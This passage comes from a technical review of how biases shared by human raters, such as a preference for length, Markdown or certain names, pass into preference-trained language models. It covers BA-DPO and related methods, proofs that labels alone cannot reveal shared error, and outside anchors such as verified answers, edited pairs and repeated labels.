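The pooled and shared-mean variants produced almost identical policies, so identifying the raters had little effect on the policy, but it did help describe the raters. The learned coefficients correlated with the planted biases at 0.95 for woman-coded names and 0.98 for Black-coded names, and they predicted new labels as well as the true values did. For the class that leaned against Black-coded names, the pooled coefficient predicted labels no better than chance. A developer could use individual coefficients to audit a workforce, though Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating the coefficients as personal data.

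This was a favourable test, because the simulated raters followed the same equation that BA-DPO fits. The amount of bias removed also depends on the training settings. The labels determine only the differences between raters' coefficients, so the split of the common bias between θ̄ and the policy depends on the speed of training. In a calibration run, making the policy learn four times faster reduced the share of bias removed from 93% to 72% and from 84% to 55%.

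### Tests with real raters

For a test on people, Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, which identifies its 227 raters. They dropped ties (26% of the judgements), which left 30,847 judgements of 10,461 comparisons. They counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response. When a comparison included a long response, that response won 73% of the time, or 0.99 in log-odds.

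The next table gives the results for the small model. The accuracy gap is the policy's accuracy at predicting raters' picks on pairs where one response is long, minus its accuracy on other pairs. A policy that relies on length should have a large positive gap.

| Method | Average answer (tokens) | Added length removed | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | | |
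| DPO | 385 | | 12.6 |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 341 | 45% | 1.9 |
| BA-DPO, shared mean | 335 | 51% | 0.1 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | −6% | 12.2 |
| R-DPO | 311 | 77% | −4.0 |
| SamPO | 421 | −38% | 8.8 |

R-DPO and SamPO are designed to correct for length. R-DPO adds a length penalty and seems to overcorrect. Its policy was worse at predicting picks when length differed, because it favoured the shorter response. At the penalty's published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens. SamPO stops longer responses from counting for more in the loss just because they have more tokens, but its answers were longer than DPO's. On the 8-billion-parameter model, BA-DPO again removed about half of the added length, and R-DPO removed 89%.

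Nobody knows whether half is the right amount, because MultiPref has no verified measure of quality to separate useful detail from padding. The accuracy gap doesn't answer this either. In a related set of runs, the small model's accuracy on pairs of similar length was only about 52% under both DPO and BA-DPO. The correction closed the gap by lowering accuracy on the other pairs from 64% to about 52%. This is good evidence that the policy stopped relying on length, though it does little to show that the policy had learned much about quality.

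The same raters favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, with log-odds of 0.98. Yet DPO raised the share of formatted answers only from 58% to 62%, which is within the normal variation between runs. Two attributes with similar bias in the labels can have very different effects on a policy. One likely reason is that only 26% of judgements involved a difference in formatting, compared with 59% for length.

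### Attributes that nobody declared

BA-DPO corrects only for attributes that the developer names and can detect in a response. When Ferrara and colleagues declared the gender coding of the names but not the racial coding, the policy still signed with a Black-coded name 99% of the time. The gender correction removed only 28% of the shift instead of 89%. The policy had settled on names that were both Black-coded and woman-coded, so the undeclared racial bias also produced a gender bias.

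Correcting for one attribute can make another worse. On MultiPref, a strong length penalty cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown to 70%, a higher share than under DPO. Developers who correct for length should check formatting, confidence and agreement with the user afterwards.

Movva and colleagues' sparse autoencoder could suggest attributes to declare, but the developer would still have to decide which of them are biases.

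### Tastes worth serving

Advocates of personalisation would object to calling these preferences biases. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that much of the variation between raters is legitimate, as when some want a concise definition and others want examples. If 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats, a single reward favours directness for everyone. Training on such labels serves an "average user" who may not exist. The paper cites gains of 15–30% from personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks.

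This is a good objection to removing a preference for lists. It also shows a limit of BA-DPO, which tries to remove whatever the developer declares, even for users who want it. Eldagla and colleagues' results show that the evidence that current reward models can learn such tastes from preference labels is weaker than the argument for serving them.

The argument doesn't extend to errors. A personalised reward model trained on someone who believes that Jupiter has the most moons would learn to name Jupiter, and one trained on someone who enjoys flattery would learn to flatter. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation risks manipulation and filter bubbles, and proposes to allow it only within safety limits that apply to every user. To set those limits, someone has to decide which preferences the system should serve and which it should correct, as they do when declaring an attribute in BA-DPO.

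## What labels cannot settle and what outside evidence adds

Severity estimates, ideal ratings, Dawid–Skene accuracies and BA-DPO's coefficients all go wrong when every rater has the same trait. A better algorithm would not help, because different combinations of quality and shared error can produce exactly the same labels, and an analyst who has only the labels can't tell which combination produced them.

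### The proof for scores

Suppose rater j gives a response the score

s_j = q + e_j

where q is the response's true quality and e_j is the rater's error. Take any function h of the response, such as one extra point for every hundred words. Add h to the quality and subtract it from every rater's error:

(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j

Different shared errors can produce exactly the same scores, and therefore the same averages, agreement coefficients, disagreement between raters and anything else an analyst can calculate from the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove this for shared errors that differ by a function that averages zero over the possible responses to a prompt. They conclude that recovering shared error requires outside evidence or an extra assumption about how the scores arise.

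Suppose three raters give a short response 5, 6 and 7 points, and a long response 6, 7 and 8. The long response may be a point better. The two may also be equally good, if every rater adds a point for length, or the short response may be a point better, if every rater adds two. Ratings from a thousand more raters with the same habits would not show which explanation is correct.

The methods in earlier sections produce an answer because they rule out most choices of h in advance. Dawid–Skene, for instance, assumes that only the true answer makes raters agree. Such assumptions may be correct, but analysts can only partly test them.

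### The version for comparisons

Comparisons have the same problem. In BA-DPO's model, the log-odds that rater k picks response a over response b are

r(a) − r(b) + θ_k(δ_a − δ_b)

where, as before, δ marks the attribute and θ_k is the rater's bias towards it. Add a constant c to the reward of every response with the attribute, and subtract c from every rater's bias. The reward difference changes by c(δ_a − δ_b) and the bias term by −c(δ_a − δ_b), so the log-odds stay the same.

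The table applies this with c = 0.4 to two raters who compare a long response with a short one.

| | Reward of long minus short | Bias of rater 1 | Bias of rater 2 | Rater 1 picks long | Rater 2 picks long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters like length | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 69% | 55% |
| Only rater 1 likes length | +0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 69% | 55% |

The short response is better in the first row and the long one in the second, but the raters' picks are the same in both rows. The difference between the raters' biases is also 0.6 in both. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, in general, if the raters overlap, the labels determine every difference between their biases but not the common level.

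The main step of the proof starts with two sets of rewards and biases that predict the same probabilities for every label. On a comparison where only one response has the attribute, any change in the reward gap from one set to the other must be offset by an opposite change in the rater's bias. The reward gap is the same for everyone who judged that comparison, so all their biases must change by the same amount. If raters 1 and 2 share one such comparison, and raters 2 and 3 share another, then all three biases must change by the same amount.

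If groups of raters have no prompts in common, each group's biases are measured from its own unknown baseline. Raters in PRISM and Community Alignment seldom judge the same prompts, so an analyst who compares their biases has to assume that the reward model generalises correctly between prompts.

The choice of c strongly affects the policy. Moving c from the biases into the reward multiplies the odds of a response with the attribute, rather than the same response without it, by e^(c/β). With c = 0.4 and β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 55.

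### What a split vote can mean

If a dataset omits rater identities, the analyst can't recover even the differences between raters. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider a comparison on which half the labels favour each response. This split could arise because every rater chooses inconsistently, because half the raters firmly prefer one response and half the other, or because nobody has a preference and the format forces them to pick at random. The labels look the same in all three cases, but the first calls for averaging out the noise, the second for personalising the model, and the third for letting raters abstain.

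Showing the same comparison to the same rater twice separates lasting disagreement from inconsistency. Let D_different be how often two different raters disagree, and D_same how often a rater contradicts their own earlier pick. If picks count as +1 and −1, the variance between raters in their average pick is

τ = 2(D_different − D_same)

If different raters disagree 40% of the time and raters contradict themselves 25% of the time, τ is 0.30. It would be 0.80 if raters never contradicted themselves, so about 38% of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters. Offering a "no preference" option shows how many raters have no preference, which repeated labels from the same raters can't show.

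The formula assumes that raters make a fresh judgment the second time. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will seem to hold a firmer view than they do, so it makes sense to wait a few weeks between ratings.

Classifying a single comparison this way takes many labels. For the cases Saravanan and colleagues simulate, their formula requires about 9,000 repeated pairs of labels to guarantee a 95% probability of classifying one comparison correctly. In the simulations, 64 or fewer repeated pairs were enough, along with 512 ordinary labels, but that is still far more than developers collect. Estimating an average over many comparisons takes far fewer labels per comparison, since each needs only two raters and one repeat.

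Repeats and abstentions help explain why raters disagree. But a trait common to all the raters changes the overall share of votes for a response, and neither technique shows how much of that share is error.

### Recovering quality from diverse raters

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems that seem to contradict this limit, because they recover hidden quality from preference data. Both treat a response as a combination of hidden variables, some relevant to quality and some spurious.

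The first result assumes that the developer has measured the spurious attribute, such as length. If that attribute influences the responses enough, the developer can recover all the hidden variables that are statistically independent of it, though possibly in a transformed form. A reward model trained only on those variables can't respond to the attribute.

The result depends on defining "spurious" as everything related to the measured attribute. If better answers in the data tend to be longer because they contain useful detail, the method discards the detail along with the padding. The lawyers' documents described earlier are an extreme case, because the better document was almost always longer. The developer supplies the outside information by deciding that length and everything related to it should not count.

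The second result requires diverse raters but no measured attribute. Suppose one rater responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and formatting. The analyst can recover what they have in common, accuracy and clarity. The theorem assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of the hidden variables, and that the possible weightings are at least as varied as the variables.

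What raters have in common equals quality only under two further conditions: every rater responds to every aspect of quality, and no spurious attribute influences all of them. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious attribute which everyone considers would look just like a real one. The theorem removes tastes that some raters lack and assumes that no spurious taste is universal. A single rater who ignores accuracy would also remove accuracy from the common set. Ng and colleagues' experiments cover only the case with a measured attribute.

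### Choices among three responses

What labels can reveal also depends on how many responses each rater compares. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025), which introduced EM-DPO, proves that if each rater chooses only once between two responses, the labels can't reveal how tastes vary, even with infinitely many raters, but they can if each rater chooses once among three.

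Suppose a short, a medium and a long response have lengths of −1, 0 and 1, and each rater's reward for a response is the rater's weight times the response's length. The table shows which response wins when every rater has a weight of 0, when half have a weight of 2 and half −2, and when every rater has a weight of 2.

| Raters | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to length | 33% | 33% | 33% |
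| Half like length, half dislike it | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| All like length | 2% | 12% | 87% |

Every two-way comparison would split 50–50 in the first two rows. A three-way choice distinguishes the two rows because raters with strong opposing tastes rarely choose the middle response.

The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the responses vary enough in all of those features, and that the raters' weights are unrelated to the prompts and responses they see. The last condition probably fails when raters write their own prompts.

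Three-way choices gave a modest gain over two-way choices in a test with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, and one label per simulated user. With two-way choices, EM-DPO predicted the opposites' preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy. Three-way choices raised both figures to 58.4% but lowered accuracy for the third personality from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the personalities known reached 71–77%.

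An analyst can also work out how much weight one rater gives each feature from many of that rater's choices between two responses. This takes at least as many varied comparisons as there are features, and that number can be very large. Even that minimum assumes the analyst knows how likely the rater is to pick each response, and a single choice is weak evidence of that.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion about correlations between rewards, such as whether someone who likes one bulleted answer tends to like another. They assume that rewards are jointly normal across the population. If all the average rewards are equal, every two-way comparison splits evenly whatever the correlations are. Choices of the best of three items reveal both the averages and the correlations, except for a common shift and a common scale.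 The theorem needs these choices for triples drawn from the whole set of items, but raters normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so estimating correlations between responses to different prompts would require further assumptions.

Three-way choices therefore add information about how raters differ. Developers who collect rankings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, lose some of that information when they treat each ranking as a set of separate pairs. But the last row of the table would look the same if raters had no taste for length and the longer responses were better. The developer needs evidence from outside the labels, called an anchor, to distinguish those cases.

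### Verified answers

The most direct outside evidence is a set of comparisons whose right answers someone has established. Checking every comparison would make the raters unnecessary, so the practical question is how much it helps to check a small share.

Albert and Dodd had shown in earlier work that diagnostic models with different kinds of dependence can fit equally well. In *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008), they gave some patients a definitive test and fitted the model to patients with and without that test together, which made it easier to choose between the models. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, giving even a small percentage of patients the definitive test made the error estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence.

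Albert and Dodd's simulations gave all six tests the same accuracy. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, considered tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. They varied both the accuracy of the tests and how common the infection was. The models fitted poorly when infection was rare, and the researchers concluded that partial verification is necessary then. Developers collecting safety labels have a similar problem, because harmful responses are often rare.

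Verified comparisons can also be used to estimate the level of a bias that raters share. Suppose raters choose the correct response 90% of the time when it is the longer one and 60% of the time when it is the shorter one. The log-odds of a correct pick are then 2.2 and 0.4. If the average gap in quality is the same in both groups, the first figure equals the gap plus the bias and the second equals the gap minus the bias, so the bias towards length is (2.2 − 0.4)/2 = 0.9. With one label on each of 200 verified comparisons of each kind, the standard error would be about 0.14, so a few hundred verified comparisons can give a fairly precise estimate.

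Choosing at random which comparisons to verify avoids two problems. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that accuracy estimates can be biased when only some patients receive the definitive test. Verifying only disputed comparisons would also miss mistakes that all the raters made. Albert and Dodd also considered verification that depends on the test results, so a developer can check disputed comparisons more often if the analysis accounts for it.

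Verified answers are expensive when only an expert can check them, and for many prompts they don't exist. Developers are therefore likely to estimate the bias on arithmetic, code and simple facts, then apply that estimate to advice and essays. But raters may rely on length much more, or much less, when they can't check the content.

### Two independent measures of quality

Where no verified answer exists, a developer can compare the raters with another measure of quality, such as a strong reward model. This measure has its own error η, so it equals q + η, and rater j's estimated error is e_j − η. The same η appears in every rater's estimate, so the developer can't distinguish it from error the raters share. If the raters' shared error has a variance of 0.3 and the measure's independent error has a variance of 0.5, the developer will estimate a shared variance of 0.8.

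Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two measures, with errors η₁ and η₂. For raters i and j,

Cov(e_i − η₁, e_j − η₂) = Cov(e_i, e_j)

if η₁ and η₂ are independent of each other and of the raters' errors. The noise drops out, and the estimate returns to 0.3. In their simulations, the estimated variance stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625.

The independence assumption is hard to meet. If one of the measures has the same bias as the raters, subtracting it removes the shared error from the estimate, and the analyst finds a covariance of zero, as if the raters shared no error. An LLM judge that favors long answers as much as people do would have this effect even if the other measure were perfect. Afrin and Shihab recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a reward model.

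Afrin and Shihab's own tests show how hard it is to find a good pair of reward models. The scores of two models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers most need a substitute for verified answers. On the mathematics problems, they tried to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the error variance. With 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, compared with a typical variance estimate of 0.017. A useful guarantee would have required about 100,000 pairs of responses.

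Even with perfect measures, this method estimates only the size of the shared error. It doesn't show which responses benefit from it, so a developer can use it to decide how hard to optimise but not to correct individual labels.

### Response pairs that differ in one attribute

A researcher can also change one attribute of a response and ask raters to compare the two versions. Everything else about the response cancels out, so the log-odds of picking the version with the attribute equal the rater's bias toward that attribute plus its true value. If the attribute has no true value, the log-odds equal the bias.

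Randomising the order of responses works on the same principle, because appearing first doesn't make a response better. The name in a signature is almost as clearly irrelevant to a response's quality.

A preference for length alone is much harder to isolate, because padding an answer with repetition makes it worse and adding useful detail makes it better. Having a language model adjust the length can also alter the tone or introduce mistakes.

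Measuring the average bias requires knowing which rater cast each vote. Suppose half the raters have a bias of 3 and half have a bias of −1. The average is 1, but the version with the attribute wins only 61% of the time, or log-odds of 0.45. Ferrara and colleagues' simulated raters show the same effect. Their average bias towards Black-coded names was 1.13, but in pairs that differed only in the name, those names won with log-odds of 0.70. Several edited pairs per rater would give a better estimate, but those labels would have little other use in training a reward model.

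### Raters who lack the trait

Knowing that one rater is unbiased can be enough to fix the level of bias for all the others. In the earlier table, if the developer knows that rater 2 has no preference for length, only the second row remains possible. Rater 1's bias is then 0.6, and the developer can place any other rater with overlapping comparisons on the same scale. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgements from raters known to be unbiased, but they have not tested this.

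Such raters are hard to identify because their labels show only how they differ from other raters. Picking the person with the smallest estimated bias doesn't solve this, since the estimate already depends on an assumption about whose labels are unbiased. A knowledge gap is the easiest trait to screen for, because a test with verified answers can show who has the knowledge. Tastes are harder to screen for, and the attorneys' apparent preference for longer documents suggests that expertise does not remove them. Each trait needs its own check, because someone who is indifferent to length may still be impressed by confidence.

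### A declared target rate

A developer can instead decide how often the policy should show the attribute. By default, BA-DPO roughly keeps the starting model's rate, including any bias in it. The developer can also set a target, such as using woman-coded and man-coded names equally often, and search for the value of c that achieves it. If the trained policy uses woman-coded names 96% of the time and β is 0.1, reducing the reward for responses with those names by 0.1 × ln(0.96/0.04), or about 0.32, lowers the rate to 50%.

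Setting a target rate needs no extra labels, and it works well when there is a good reason for a particular rate. But the target is a decision about how the policy should behave and provides no evidence about quality. There is no similar argument for the right average answer length. A fixed rate can also hide errors on individual prompts, since a policy could reach the right average length by giving long answers to simple questions and short answers to hard ones.

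### What to record during collection

Some of the necessary information costs little to record while raters are working but is impossible to reconstruct later. Four features of the data are especially useful:

- **Rater identities.** A code that stays the same across a person's labels is enough.
- **Overlap.** Raters should share some comparisons in which only one response has the attribute of interest. Overlap on other comparisons doesn't link their biases.
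- **Randomised order.** The dataset should store the order that each rater saw.
- **Repeated comparisons.** A small share of comparisons should return to the same rater later, in a new random order.

A "no preference" option is also worth including, and developers should keep those answers instead of dropping them as ties. Only part of the dataset needs labels from several raters or repeat labels from the same rater.

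*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that even minimal information about raters can improve a policy, and that full feedback from every type of rater lets training approach the best single policy. That policy maximises the average of the raters' rewards, so it still includes any error they all share.

Recording raters' identities creates a privacy risk. Ferrara and colleagues' advice to treat estimated biases as personal data also applies to the identifiers. For example, a coefficient for Black-coded names estimates a worker's racial attitudes. An employer could use it to discipline or dismiss them, even though the estimate may rest on a few dozen picks. Replacing raters' names with codes helps, but a contractor who keeps the key can still identify everyone. Developers can reduce the risk by using new codes for each project, restricting access to individual estimates and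 publishing only group results.

### When quality is a matter of taste

Each of these anchors requires someone to decide what counts as quality. There is no fact to verify in the choice between a list and a paragraph. Edited pairs can show how strongly raters prefer lists, but not whether a policy should follow that preference. Recruiting raters who are indifferent to lists would replace the majority's taste with that of an unusual minority.

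Keeping the starting model's rate is no more neutral, because that rate reflects the tastes of the people who wrote its training data. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of anchor normative and say the people it affects should help decide which attributes count as bias.

The decision also depends on the raters' role. A shared preference for lists belongs in the reward if the raters have the authority to decide how a public chatbot should write, but it is a source of error if their job is to judge whether medical answers are correct. The labels could be identical in both cases, so the developer has to decide what the raters' role is before choosing an anchor.
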